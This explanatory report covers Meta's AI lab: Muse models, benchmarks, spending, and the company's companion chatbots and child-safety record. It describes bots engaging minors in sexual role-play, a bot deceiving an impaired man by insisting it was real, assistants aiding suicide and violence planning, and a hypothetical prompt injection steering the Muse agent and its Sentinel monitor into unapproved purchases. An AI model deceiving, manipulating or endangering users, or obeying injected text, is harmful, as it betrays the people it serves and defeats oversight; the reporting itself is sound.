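"TBD" stands for "to be determined", a placeholder name that the group kept. The memo's first principle applied mainly to this group. The rest of the organization still had thousands of people until Meta began cutting FAIR and other teams in October.

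### What Meta offered researchers

Most of the money in Meta's offers was stock. An employee receives a promise of shares, which vest (become the employee's property) in installments, usually over four years. If $n_t$ shares vest at date $t$, when the price is $P_t$, someone who leaves after date $T$ has earned

$$\sum_{t \le T} n_t P_t$$

The pay figures reported in the press are totals for someone who stays the full term. For example, if a $100 million grant vests in equal installments every three months over four years and the share price holds steady, someone who leaves after 11 months will have received three of the sixteen installments, or $18.75 million.

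Sam Altman of OpenAI said in June 2025 that Meta was offering his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, told employees that Altman was being dishonest. He said that only a few leadership jobs came with offers of about that size, and that the money wasn't a signing bonus. Lucas Beyer, one of three researchers who had just left OpenAI's Zurich office for Meta, denied getting such a bonus.

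Bloomberg reported that Meta's pay package for Ruoming Pang, who had led Apple's work on AI models, was worth more than $200 million. The New York Times reported that Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, turned down an offer of about $125 million over four years, then accepted one of about $250 million after meeting Zuckerberg.

The largest reported offer went to Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of the startup Thinking Machines Lab. The Wall Street Journal reported that it could have been worth $1.5 billion over at least six years. Meta spokesman Andy Stone called that description "inaccurate and ridiculous" and pointed out that the value of any package depends on the share price. The two sides may disagree less than it seems, since the Journal's figure already assumed top bonuses and an extraordinary rise in Meta's stock.

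### Who refused and who left

Tulloch refused at first. Mira Murati declined to sell Thinking Machines, which she runs, and Ilya Sutskever turned down Meta's approach for his company, Safe Superintelligence. Meta hired that company's chief executive, Daniel Gross, instead. Some researchers evidently turned down a fortune because they preferred to run their own lab or distrusted Meta's plans.

Two recruits, Avi Verma and Ethan Knight, went back to OpenAI within about a month. Tulloch, a co-founder of Thinking Machines, joined Meta in October 2025 and left in September 2026. Luke Metz, another co-founder, returned to OpenAI in January 2026 and joined Meta that August.

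These cases show that vesting has limits as a way to keep researchers, because a rival that wants someone badly enough can replace the stock that person would forfeit. They don't establish how well Meta keeps its researchers overall, since people at every leading lab change employers often and Meta publishes no figures for the group.

### What "personal superintelligence" means

Zuckerberg explained the lab's purpose in a short public letter, "Personal Superintelligence", on July 30, 2025. He wrote, without giving evidence, that Meta had begun to see its AI systems improve themselves, slowly but undeniably, and that superintelligence was "now in sight".

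The letter argues mainly from history that most people farmed to survive two centuries ago, and that better tools gradually freed them to spend time on things they chose. Zuckerberg wanted to continue this trend by giving each person a superintelligence that knows them well and helps them reach their own goals. He contrasted this with people in the industry who, in his account, wanted to automate all valuable work and have humanity live on "a dole of its output". He expected smart glasses that pick up what the wearer sees and hears to become people's main computers.

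The contrast between personal AI and automating work is hard to find in the technology, and "personal" describes the customers Meta most wants better than it describes what the models can do. In the podcast episode *Muse Wonder* (Cheeky Pint, 2026), Zuckerberg said that Meta trains its models end to end to be good personal agents, which is why it puts so much effort into getting them to understand images and video. His agent watches him practice martial arts and coaches him between rounds, and Wang's buys obscure teas. But a model that can do a person's errands can also do an employee's job. Meta tests its latest models on legal and financial work and sells access to developers, who may use them to replace staff.

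Giving everyone the best model would also cost far more than Meta earns from them. Its 2025 revenue came to about $56 for each daily user. In October 2026 the testing company Artificial Analysis paid $4.54 per task, on average, to run Meta's Muse Wonder through a set of difficult benchmarks. At that price,

$$\frac{\$56}{\$4.54} \approx 12 \text{ tasks per person per year.}$$

Most requests are much easier than a benchmark task, and Meta's cost is presumably below what it charges developers. Prices also fall quickly. Still, Meta's plan for Muse Wonder reflects the problem. Paying subscribers to the Muse agent app get the model first, and Meta intends to use it to develop specialized models for everyone else, which would be helpful but not as good.

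Another difficulty is whose goals the agent serves. Someone may want to sleep more and also want to watch another video at midnight. The letter promises an agent that helps people become who they aspire to be, which favors sleep, while Meta's advertising business earns more from the video. Subscriptions would reduce that conflict, but advertising still supplies nearly all of Meta's revenue.

### How Meta trained Muse Spark

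The lab's first model, Muse Spark, came out on April 8, 2026. It reasons before answering and accepts images as well as text. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) describes nine months of work on three parts of the process.

The first was pretraining, in which the model learns to predict its data. Meta claimed that its new method reached the same ability as Llama 4 Maverick with less than a tenth of the computing. It trained a series of small models and fitted a curve to their results. Such curves typically have the form

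$$L(C) = L_0 + aC^{-b}$$

where $L$ is the model's prediction error, $C$ is the amount of computing, and the other letters are constants found by experiment. Comparing how much computing two methods need to reach the same $L$ gives the saving.

Maverick used 17 billion weights per token and trained on about 22 trillion tokens. At the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token, its training took roughly $2.2 \times 10^{24}$ operations. A tenfold reduction would bring that to $2.2 \times 10^{23}$, about half of what FAIR had used four years earlier to train OPT-175B, a far weaker model.

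A saving that large would explain how a new team caught up so fast, but Maverick was an easy model to beat, since it was a year old and had disappointed developers when it came out. The comparison also covers only pretraining and doesn't show how much computing Muse Spark itself used, which could have been much more than Maverick used.

Reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for solving problems, came second. Meta reported that as this training continued, the model got better both at solving a problem in one attempt and at solving it at least once in 16 attempts. The second measure matters because training can raise the first just by making the model repeat the solutions it already finds most easily, in which case the second would stall or fall. Accuracy also rose on problems kept out of training.

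The third part was controlling how long the model thinks. Meta's reward was, in simplified form,

$$R = \text{correctness} - \lambda \times \text{length of reasoning}$$

where $\lambda$ sets the price of each extra token. On competition mathematics, the model first improved by thinking longer. Then the penalty led it to solve the same problems with far fewer tokens, and after that its reasoning grew again as it took on harder ones. A company that serves billions of people has a strong reason to want this, because every token costs money.

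Meta added a "Contemplating" mode for hard problems, in which several copies of the model work in parallel. Meta reported a score of 58% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions. More than 1,000 physicians helped the company prepare training data on health. Meta admitted that the model lagged in programming and long autonomous tasks.

### From Muse Spark to Muse Spark 1.3

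Independent tests broadly supported Meta's account. Artificial Analysis combines about ten benchmarks into one score, the Intelligence Index. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark* (2026) gives the new model 52, behind only Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Llama 4 Maverick had scored 18, although part of the gap exists because Muse Spark reasons before answering and Maverick doesn't. Muse Spark also used fewer tokens to complete the tests than Claude Opus 4.6, 58 million compared with 157 million. Its results on practical office work were mediocre.

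Scores from different months are not directly comparable. Artificial Analysis (2026) shifted the index toward agentic tasks in June, which lowered Muse Spark's score from 52 to 43 although the model had not changed. The table therefore includes scores on a single version of the index, 4.3, from October. A dash means there is no comparable figure.

| Model | Released in 2026 | Score when new | Highest score by any model then | Score on version 4.3 |
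|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark | April 8 | 52 | — | — |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | July | 51 | 60 | 34 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | August | 54 | 61 | 40 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | September 2 | 62 | 66 | 48 |
| Muse Wonder | October 12 | 52 | — | 52 |

The last column, from Artificial Analysis' *Meta*, shows a gain of 18 points in three months on the same tests.

Muse Spark 1.1 was the first Meta model that outside developers could pay to use, according to *Meta Sparks A Price War*. Zuckerberg said the aim was strong models "at very low cost" (Fortune, 2026). Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.1* (2026) estimated that the model cost $0.26 per task, a third of what GPT-5.4 cost for the same overall score. Of the questions it didn't answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer to 38%, compared with 73% for its predecessor. The rate fell because the model declined to answer more often, while the share of questions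 it answered correctly dropped from 45% to 41%.

Muse Spark 1.2, released in August, did better on office work and tied Meta with SpaceX's AI unit for third place among American labs, according to Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.2* (2026).

Muse Spark 1.3 gave Meta its highest standing on the index. Its strongest setting, at first open only to partners, trailed only Anthropic's models. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.3* (2026) attributes the gain mainly to agentic tasks and science. The generally available version cost $0.55 per task, compared with $0.95 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which had the same score. Google's flagship was months late, and its best available model had fallen to tenth. "I really hate to say it, but…gemini who?" Wang wrote on X, in a post that Fortune (2026) quotes.

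### Muse Wonder

In October, Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) introduced two larger models, Muse Wonder and the stronger Muse Wonder Full. Meta trained both at Prometheus, its new data center in Ohio, and has not disclosed their size. Developers can build on Muse Wonder, but Meta restricted Muse Wonder Full to subscribers of its programming tool, Muse Code.

Meta trained the models to retrieve relevant details from past conversations, which it calls "Active Memory", and to keep working on a long task when an approach fails, which it calls "Active Focus". It also compared Muse Wonder Full with Muse Spark 1.3 on two groups of tests, one similar to the tasks it had emphasized late in training and one it had not targeted. Meta reports that at the same score on the first group, Wonder Full did better on the second, and attributes this to Wonder Full's larger base model.

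If that is right, developers cannot judge a model only by popular benchmarks, because a small model can match a large one on the tasks its developers focused on and do worse on others. Such a result would also help justify Meta's spending on data centers. But Meta chose both groups of tasks and compared only two models, which differ in more than size.

Meta charges more for its larger models, and Muse Wonder's price per token is nearly four times that of Muse Spark 1.3, which weakens Meta's position as the cheap alternative. LeMagIT's *Muse Wonder et Wonder Full* (2026) judged both models level with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol but below Claude Opus 5.5, and considered price and weak support for businesses their main handicaps.

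### Meta's position in December 2026

On October 27 Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced much of its index with harder tests, most of them private so that developers can't train on the questions. Models from Anthropic and OpenAI took the top five places, led by Claude Opus 5.5 with 58 and GPT-6 Astra with 57. Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard* lists Muse Wonder Full at 50, level with Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Muse Wonder Full scored 33% on questions about long professional documents, the only one of the nine tests where it came first.

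Eight weeks after it had almost reached the top, Meta's older Muse Spark 1.3 fell to 37 on the new tests, below the median of 44 for models in its price range, according to Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.3*. Newer rivals explain part of its lower ranking. The rest of the drop suggests that the model was better at the kinds of tasks in the old index than at difficult work in general, which fits Meta's own finding about small base models.

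Meta's rivals have since moved further ahead. By December 5, Claude Fable 5.2 led the index, followed by GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of AI Models across Intelligence, Performance, and Price*. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and the slightly stronger Gemini 4 Neon had also passed Meta.

Meta does better when people vote on models' answers. In the week to November 22, Muse Wonder came fourth on the voting site Arena (formerly LMArena), behind three Gemini models and ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 in seventh, according to *AI大模型周榜* (2026) from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. The leader was 16 points ahead of Muse Wonder, so it would win only about 52% of direct comparisons between the two. Voters mostly judge single answers, so Arena is a better guide to how pleasant a model is to talk to than to whether it can complete a day's work.

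Meta therefore ranks last of the four companies in overall ability and close to the top as a conversational assistant. That is a remarkable recovery for a lab that started over in mid-2025, but it doesn't yet support Meta's claim to be leading the way to superintelligence, which depends more on the programming and research tasks where Anthropic and OpenAI are strongest.

### Paying for it

Meta's capital spending, mostly on data centers and the equipment inside them, was $72.2 billion in 2025. In July 2026 the company expected to spend $130 billion to $145 billion that year, and in October it raised the low end of that range to $135 billion. If revenue stayed at its first-quarter rate all year, capital spending of $135 billion would equal 60% of revenue, up from 36% in 2025. Revenue usually rises toward Christmas, so the actual share should be somewhat lower.

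Prometheus is designed to draw about one gigawatt of power, roughly the average use of 800,000 American homes. A second site, Hyperion in Louisiana, could eventually draw five gigawatts. Funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl own 80% of the company building Hyperion. Meta must pay rent to that company for the site, but the arrangement keeps much of the $27 billion project's debt off Meta's accounts. In January 2026 Zuckerberg set a goal of tens of gigawatts within the decade.

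Zuckerberg recalled on the podcast that Meta had committed $100 billion or $200 billion late in 2025, before it had seen the models. At a gathering of executives in Hawaii around that time, the chief financial officer, Susan Li, repeatedly took Wang aside to stress that the model had to work. According to Witman, Li warned that failure would be "very, very bad in financial terms". Meta can use its data centers for other purposes, including advertising, but Li had reason to worry because AI chips lose value quickly and Meta cannot return them if a model disappoints.

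Meta's shares rose 6% on the day Muse Spark came out, according to Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026), but Witman writes that investors reacted badly to each increase in planned spending. They have little evidence yet that the lab itself will earn the money back. Meta's revenue grew by a third in the first quarter of 2026, but that quarter ended eight days before Muse Spark's release.

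### Manus

In December 2025 Meta agreed to buy Manus, a startup known for an AI agent that carries out research and other tasks online. The Wall Street Journal put the price at more than $2 billion. Manus had Chinese founders and had moved its headquarters from China to Singapore earlier that year. Meta said that no Chinese ownership would remain and that Manus would stop operating in China.

China's commerce ministry still began a review in January 2026, and in April the country's planning agency prohibited the purchase and ordered the companies to undo it. Meta maintained that the deal was legal. The decision showed other Chinese founders that moving a company to Singapore doesn't prevent Beijing from blocking its sale. Meta had wanted a working agent and the people who built it, and it ended up launching its own agent, Muse, that September.

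### The layoffs of 2026

Meta began the year by cutting about 1,500 jobs at Reality Labs as it moved money from virtual worlds to AI. In April it announced that it would lay off about 8,000 people, roughly a tenth of the company, starting on May 20. It also canceled about 6,000 openings. Janelle Gale, the head of human resources, told employees that the cuts would make Meta more efficient and help offset its other investments.

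The 8,000 layoffs could offset only a small part of the increase in Meta's capital spending. Even if each employee had cost $500,000 a year in pay, stock and benefits, the saving would be $4 billion, about 6% of the increase between 2025 and 2026. Zuckerberg had written nine months earlier that superintelligence could become a tool for personal empowerment or a force for replacing large parts of society. Meta did not say that AI had taken over the work of the people it dismissed, but it decided to spend less on employees while spending far more on computers.

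## AI assistants, artificial characters and the rules on children, 2023–2026

Most people who use Meta's models do so through Meta AI, a free assistant inside Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Zuckerberg said in May 2025 that a billion people used it every month. Many of them had never looked for a chatbot and came to use one because Meta added it to the apps where they already talked to friends and family.

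### Celebrity faces and homemade characters

Meta introduced the assistant in September 2023 together with 28 artificial characters, many of which used a celebrity's likeness. A game master had Snoop Dogg's face, and "Billie", an older sister who gave advice, had Kendall Jenner's. Meta deleted the characters' social-media profiles less than a year later and called them a learning experience, according to the Reuters investigation *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York* (Horwitz, 2025). It kept a version of Billie on Messenger, with a different woman's picture.

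In July 2024 Meta launched AI Studio, where users make their own characters by choosing a name and a picture and describing a personality. Meta's language model receives that description as instructions before each conversation and responds in character. A new character therefore takes almost no work to make, and Meta's apps soon offered thousands. They all run on Meta's models, so a gap in Meta's safety training or filters can affect all of them.

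Some characters from 2023 had stayed online, largely unnoticed. In December 2024 Connor Hayes, a Meta executive, told the Financial Times that he expected artificial characters to have profiles and post on Meta's apps much as people do. Users went looking and found "Liv", a Meta-run profile described as a Black queer mother of two. When the Washington Post columnist Karen Attiah asked who had made it, the chatbot answered that its creators included no Black people. It had probably made this up, since a language model doesn't normally have information about who worked on it. Meta deleted the profiles in January 2025, saying that a bug had kept people from blocking them.

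### A chatbot in the family inbox

People open ChatGPT to talk to a chatbot, but Messenger puts a character's messages in the same list as those from family and friends. Alison Lee, a former researcher in Meta's Responsible AI division, told Horwitz that people are used to treating these inboxes as personal, which makes the bots seem more human. The apps also put chatbots in front of people who might never install one, including 13-year-olds and elderly people who are easily confused.

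The assistant also has more information about its users than a stand-alone chatbot would. In January 2025 Meta said it would use details from earlier chats and from people's accounts, such as where they live and which videos they have watched. WhatsApp encrypts messages so that only the sender and the recipients can read them, but Meta can read messages sent to Meta AI. In a group chat, the assistant receives only the messages that people direct to it or share with it.

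Meta wanted people to use these conversations for more than search. Zuckerberg told Dwarkesh Patel in April 2025 that most people have fewer friends than they would like. He said artificial companions "probably" wouldn't replace human relationships but could add to them once the stigma faded.

### The public feed and the advertisements

Meta released a separate Meta AI app in April 2025 with a public feed called Discover, where people could post their chats. By June, reporters were finding posts about medical problems, legal trouble and family conflicts, some under people's real names. Meta replied that chats were private unless the user chose to share them, which took more than one step. This was accurate, but probably few people wanted to publish their medical questions under their own names. Meta later added a clearer warning.

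On December 16, 2025, Meta began using people's conversations with its AI assistant to choose the posts and advertisements they see. Meta gave the example of someone who chats about hiking and then sees hiking groups and advertisements for boots. People could opt out only by not using the assistant. The change did not at first apply in the EU, the UK or South Korea.

An advertiser can learn much more from a chat than from a "like", because people explain what they want and why. Meta said it would not use conversations about religion, politics, health, sexual orientation, race or ethnicity for advertising. To keep that promise, it needs software that recognizes those subjects. A question about treating high blood pressure is easy to classify, but a request for low-salt recipes could reveal the same condition without mentioning it.

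### The Muse app

Meta made a stronger promise for Muse, the agent app it launched in the United States on September 8, 2026. It said Muse conversations would stay out of its advertising business, according to Constantin (2026) in *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent that books, buys and negotiates*. The app is for people 18 and over, ABC News reported in *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026).

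Muse can draft and send emails, book services, look for or negotiate better prices, order groceries and call customer service, according to ABC News' *What to know about Meta's Muse AI agent* (2026). The article also reports that some experts are worried about privacy. An agent that runs errands may need access to a person's email and shopping accounts, so it can do more harm than an assistant that only answers questions if it makes a mistake or an attacker takes control of it.

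Meta has put several safeguards around this access. Meta's *Introducing Muse* describes a "Secure VM", a separate virtual computer with its own browser, where each person's agent works. Muse plans a task and carries it out after the user authorizes it. Schenck (2026) writes in *Meta tackles agentic AI with the launch of Muse* that a second agent, Sentinel, checks that Muse does nothing online that the user hasn't approved.

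The separate computer limits what a hijacked agent can reach, but the agent still needs real permissions to be useful. If a shop's web page contains hidden text telling the agent to buy a more expensive product, the agent may do so even if the browser is perfectly secure. Sentinel could catch this by comparing the purchase with the user's request, unless the same text misleads Sentinel too. The comparison is harder when the request is vague. If someone tells Muse to "sort out my phone bill", it isn't clear whether they have approved a new two-year contract.

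Many online shops report their sales to Meta to measure their advertisements. An advertising promise limited to conversations would not cover a purchase that Muse made and the shop then reported.

### The Wall Street Journal's tests

In April 2025, the Wall Street Journal published the first detailed evidence of how Meta's bots behaved with minors. Over several months, its reporters had held hundreds of conversations with Meta AI and user-made characters, using some test accounts registered to minors. The bots would engage in sexual role-play with users who said they were underage, sometimes in celebrity voices licensed to Meta. The bot with the voice of the wrestler John Cena did so with a user who claimed to be a 14-year-old girl. The Journal also found overtly sexualized underage characters, according to Aaj News' *Zuckerberg blocked AI chatbot sex limits for minors, court says*.

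Meta called the tests manufactured and said that sexual content made up 0.02% of the responses its bots gave to users under 18 in a 30-day period. It still made changes so that accounts registered to minors could no longer get sexual role-play from the main assistant.

The percentage is less reassuring than it looks, because Meta didn't give the total. If teenagers received 500 million responses in that month, the number with sexual content would be

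$$500{,}000{,}000 \times 0.0002 = 100{,}000.$$

The Journal's reporters were trying to provoke such conversations, so their tests show that a teenager who tried could have one, but not how often ordinary teenagers did. That month the advocacy group ParentsTogether Action also warned parents about Meta's chatbot, Common Dreams reported.

### "GenAI: Content Risk Standards"

On August 14, 2025, Reuters revealed that Meta's own rules had allowed some of this behavior. Horwitz had obtained "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", an internal document of more than 200 pages that defined for staff and contractors what the company's chatbots were allowed to produce.

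Such rules matter because workers' ratings of a model's answers steer its training. If the rules allow a flirtatious reply to a child, a worker who follows them has no reason to mark it down, so the ratings would not teach the model to avoid such replies.

The table draws on Horwitz's account and a second Reuters article, which Global News published as *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*.

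| Subject | What the rules allowed | What they prohibited |
|---|---|---|
| Minors | "Romantic or sensual" conversation with a child, and praise of a shirtless eight-year-old's body | Describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable |
| Race | A paragraph arguing that Black people are "dumber than white people" | Hate speech in general |
| Medicine | Telling someone that doctors usually treat advanced colon cancer with "healing quartz crystals" | Definitive medical advice in phrases such as "I recommend" |
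| Public figures | A false article saying that a living British royal has a sexually transmitted infection, if labeled untrue | Nude images of Taylor Swift |
| Violence | An image of a boy punching a girl, or of adults being punched or kicked | Images of death or gore |

According to the standards, acceptable answers weren't necessarily "ideal or even preferable". A company may reasonably tolerate a clumsy answer it wouldn't recommend, but that doesn't explain why the standards allowed sensual conversation with a child.

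Under Meta's medical rule, a bot could describe a useless cancer treatment as normal practice but couldn't say "I recommend" it, even though a frightened patient might easily act on either statement. The bots did open their chats with a warning that information might be inaccurate.

Evelyn Douek, who studies speech regulation at Stanford Law School, was puzzled that Meta would let its bots generate some of this material. She said a company that produces such content is in a different position from one that lets users post it, though she thought the legal questions were unsettled.

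According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the standards. Meta confirmed that the document was authentic. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, said that the examples involving children "were and are erroneous and inconsistent with our policies" and that Meta had removed them after Reuters asked about them. He admitted that the company had enforced its ban on such conversations inconsistently.

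People who approve a 200-page document may not read every example, so Stone could be right that the senior staff never meant to allow this. But somebody had set a cutoff at age 13 for one kind of sexual language, which suggests that the writers had thought about the subject. Stone said Meta had not revised the other passages Reuters had flagged. Meta left in place the rules permitting false information and romantic role-play with adults, did not comment on the race example, and declined to release the new version.

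### Thongbue Wongbandue

Horwitz's other article that day was about Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old retired chef in New Jersey. He had never fully recovered from a stroke and had recently gotten lost in his own neighborhood. In March 2025 he exchanged messages on Messenger with "Big sis Billie", the later version of Kendall Jenner's character.

His first message was the single letter "T", apparently a typing error. The bot's replies soon turned romantic, though he never asked for romantic role-play. He told it he had had a stroke and was confused. The bot suggested meeting in person. When he asked repeatedly whether it was real, it replied "I'm REAL" and gave him an address in New York and a door code.

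On the evening of March 25 he hurried off to catch a train, although his family had tried all day to stop him. He fell near a parking lot, injured his head and neck, and died three days later. Meta declined to comment on his death or to explain why it let bots say they were real. It said only that Big sis Billie was not Jenner and didn't claim to be.

The bot had given him the reason for the trip, though the fall was an accident and a man in his condition might have fallen on another errand. The bot's messages contradicted a notice at the top of the chat, which said that they were generated by AI and that some might be inaccurate. Its first few texts had pushed that notice off the screen. The letters "AI" remained in small type under the character's name, near a blue check mark that Meta uses to mark a profile as authentic.

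New York has since required companion chatbots to tell people they aren't human at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours. That might not have helped Bue much, since his whole exchange ran to about a thousand words and already began with a notice. A rule against claiming to be human would have addressed the problem directly, but Meta's content standards had none. Four months after his death, Big sis Billie was still proposing dates and invited a Reuters reporter to a real rooftop bar in Manhattan.

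Robert Mahari of Stanford's CodeX center argued in Tech Policy Press' *Experts React to Reuters Reports on Meta's AI Chatbot Policies* (2025) that vulnerable people include anyone who is lonely. He worried that lawmakers would protect children with age limits but do little for adults. Most of Meta's later changes were for teenagers.

### Zuckerberg's part in the rules

Employees told Reuters that Zuckerberg had scolded product managers in 2024 for being too cautious about digital companions and complained that safety restrictions made the bots boring. Meta had no comment on that account.

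More evidence came out in January 2026 through a child-safety lawsuit that New Mexico had filed against Meta in 2023. Internal messages showed that Meta's child-safety staff had objected in early 2024 to companions built for romantic role-play, including ones that posed as minors. According to notes of a February 2024 meeting, Zuckerberg wanted the policy to be less restrictive than staff had proposed and to stress choice and "non-censorship". In another message, an employee wrote that the team had pushed to let parents turn the chatbots off, but that the heads of generative AI had refused and called it Zuckerberg's decision.

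Nick Clegg, then president of global affairs, worried that sexual conversations might become teenagers' main use of the companions. In an email that Aaj News quotes, he asked whether Meta wanted its products to be known for this and predicted an "inevitable societal backlash".

Stone accused New Mexico of picking documents selectively. He said they showed Zuckerberg directing that younger users not have access to explicit bots and that adults not be able to create underage bots for romance, and the messages support him on that. Zuckerberg evidently opposed explicit material for younger teenagers but wanted looser rules than his safety staff did, so the headline claim that he blocked limits on sexual chat for minors is too simple. The dispute over parental controls is more damaging, because Meta later adopted the kind of control its safety staff had requested.

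### Congress, the FTC and the states

Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation the day after the Reuters articles. Hawley (2025), in *Hawley Letter to Meta re AI Chatbots Engaging Romantically with Kids*, demanded every draft and version of the standards, a list of the products they governed, and Meta's methods for blocking romantic exchanges with minors. He also asked who had approved the policies and how long they had been in force, and set a deadline of September 19. Senator Edward Markey reminded Zuckerberg that he had warned Meta in 2023 about chatbots and young people, and again asked the company to keep minors off them.

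Forty-four attorneys general wrote to Meta and other chatbot companies on August 25. They warned that the companies would "answer for it" if they knowingly harmed children (Cole, 2025, *Attorneys General To AI Chatbot Companies*). Texas had already begun investigating AI Studio over whether Meta was misleadingly presenting chatbots as mental health tools.

The Federal Trade Commission followed on September 11 with orders to Meta, Instagram and five other companies. It asked how they test their companion chatbots, limit children's use of them, make money from them and handle what people tell the chatbots. The FTC uses this kind of order to study an industry. The companies have to answer, but the FTC isn't accusing them of breaking the law.

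New Mexico has gone further than the other states. After winning its case against Meta over harm to children in 2026, it obtained a direct ban on romantic and sexualized chatbot conversations with minors. Attorney General Raúl Torrez said that a national settlement in August 2026, which mostly concerned Facebook and Instagram, lacked this protection (Gioino, 2026, *Meta’s $18 billion settlement leaves out the child protections*). He had also begun drafting a state law on AI chatbot safety for children.

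Other states may bring their own chatbot cases. Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, said on the day of the settlement that chatbots "pose a comparable concern" to social media (Whitford and Miller, 2026, *AI chatbots offer next front for US state AGs following Meta settlement*).

### What Meta changed for teenagers

Two weeks after the Reuters articles, Meta said it was training its bots not to discuss self-harm, suicide or eating disorders with teenagers, and to avoid inappropriate romantic conversations with them. It also limited which characters teenagers could use. AllMind AI's *Meta updates chatbot rules to avoid inappropriate topics with teen users* describes these as interim measures. In October 2025 Meta announced that parents would be able to turn off private chats with characters altogether.

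In January 2026, before those controls were ready, Meta announced that it would suspend teenagers' access to the characters worldwide in the coming weeks, until it had a new version with parental controls. The suspension also covered people who gave an adult birthday but whom Meta's software classified as teenagers. Teenagers could still use the main assistant.

This was the strongest of Meta's measures, because it didn't depend on a bot detecting a dangerous conversation or on a parent changing a setting. It came just before New Mexico's case went to trial, so legal pressure may have affected the timing.

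Meta then gave parents tools to supervise teenagers' use of the assistant. In April 2026 it began showing parents the topics their teenagers had raised with the AI in its social apps. In July it said it would alert parents when a teenager's chats suggest a risk of suicide, according to ABC News' *Meta says it will alert parents if teen AI chats suggest suicide* (2026). In October it extended supervision to the separate Meta AI app. Parents can see the topics from the past seven days without reading the conversations, and can choose a stricter content setting, according to Hutchinson's *Meta adds parental oversight to Meta AI app* (2026).

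Showing parents only the topics is a sensible compromise, since a teenager who knows a parent will read every word may stop asking for help. But a parent couldn't tell from a label such as "relationships" whether the teenager had asked for advice or the bot had started flirting. Parents also have to turn supervision on, so it doesn't cover children whose parents don't know about it or aren't interested.

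### Tests of the assistant since August 2025

Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that rates media for families, published tests of Meta AI two weeks after the Reuters articles. Its testers used accounts registered to teenagers and raised subjects such as suicide and eating disorders over many messages. The assistant responded appropriately, for example by giving a crisis line number, in only about one in five conversations. In one conversation, it helped to plan a joint suicide and later brought it up again unprompted. Meta said it did not permit content that encouraged suicide or eating disorders and was working on the problems. Most of the testing took place before Meta's interim changes, so the results are a baseline for judging those changes.

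That November, Common Sense and psychiatrists at Stanford tested Meta AI, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini as sources of mental health support for teenagers, and judged all four unsafe for that purpose. The assistants often handled a single explicit statement well but did worse in long conversations where signs of illness emerged gradually, a failure that tests using one alarming sentence at a time would miss.

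The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, and CNN tested ten chatbots in late 2025. Their researchers posed as teenagers who seemed to be planning violence, including school shootings, and asked for practical information such as where to find targets or weapons. Meta AI assisted in 97% of its responses, second only to Perplexity's 100%. Claude and Snapchat's My AI refused more than half the time, so Meta could have done much better with existing technology. Meta said it had taken steps to fix the problem after learning of the results. The researchers chose scenarios meant to expose failures, so 97% is a poor estimate of how the assistant treats teenagers in general. The comparison with its rivals is still fair because all ten chatbots faced similar requests.

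New Mexico's trial also revealed results from Meta's June 2025 test of a chatbot product. Damon McCoy, a New York University computer scientist who testified for the state, said the product had failed Meta's standards in 66.8% of test conversations about child sexual exploitation and 54.8% of those about suicide and self-harm. Stone replied that Meta had decided not to release the product because of those results, and that the purpose of testing is to find such problems. Meta has not published comparable figures for the assistant it did release to teenagers.

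## What harm on Facebook and Instagram shows about Meta's AI conduct

Meta ran social networks for almost two decades before it released an AI assistant, and many critics expect it to treat AI as it treated Facebook and Instagram. Their argument has four steps:

1. Meta learned, often from its own research, that its products were harming people.
2. It often chose growth over the fix that its staff proposed.
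3. The same people and incentives now govern its AI.
4. Outsiders should therefore expect similar choices about AI.

Leaked documents and court records make it possible to check the first two steps.

### Myanmar

In August 2017 Myanmar's army began a campaign of killing, rape and arson against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, and more than 700,000 of them fled to Bangladesh. Soldiers and nationalist monks had spent years spreading hatred of the Rohingya on Facebook, which was the internet for most users in Myanmar. UN investigators concluded in 2018 that Facebook had been "a useful instrument for those seeking to spread hate" and called its response "slow and ineffective".

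Documentary filmmaker Aela Callan warned a Facebook vice president about the problem in November 2013, and other visitors to the company repeated the warning in 2014 and 2015. Reuters later found that in early 2015 only two people reviewing posts for Facebook spoke Burmese. Facebook banned the commander of Myanmar's army in August 2018, a year after the massacres began, and admitted that November that it had not done enough.

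Myanmar fits the first step only loosely, because the warnings came from outsiders. It fits the second as a case of neglect. There is no known record of an executive weighing a fix against growth, but Facebook kept adding users in a country where it could barely read their posts. The company's 2015 revenue of $17.9 billion could easily have paid for hundreds of Burmese speakers.

### The 2018 change to the news feed

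In January 2018 Zuckerberg announced that Facebook's news feed would favor "meaningful social interactions" over passive watching. The Wall Street Journal obtained internal documents describing the points system behind the change. In simplified form, a post's score was

$$S = L + 5R + 30C$$

where $L$ is the number of likes, $R$ counts simple reshares and reactions such as the angry face, and $C$ counts substantial comments. A holiday photo with 100 likes scores 100. A political post with 20 likes, 20 angry faces and 20 long, furious comments scores 720. The real system used predicted interactions and gave extra weight to those between friends.

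Facebook's researchers soon warned of "unhealthy side effects" on politics and news. One Polish party told the company that it had raised its share of negative posts from half to 80% because they now spread better. Staff proposed removing the boost for posts that the software predicted people would reshare many times. Facebook did this for political and health posts in spring 2020. According to an employee's notes of a meeting that April, Zuckerberg would not extend the change if there was a "material tradeoff" with interactions.

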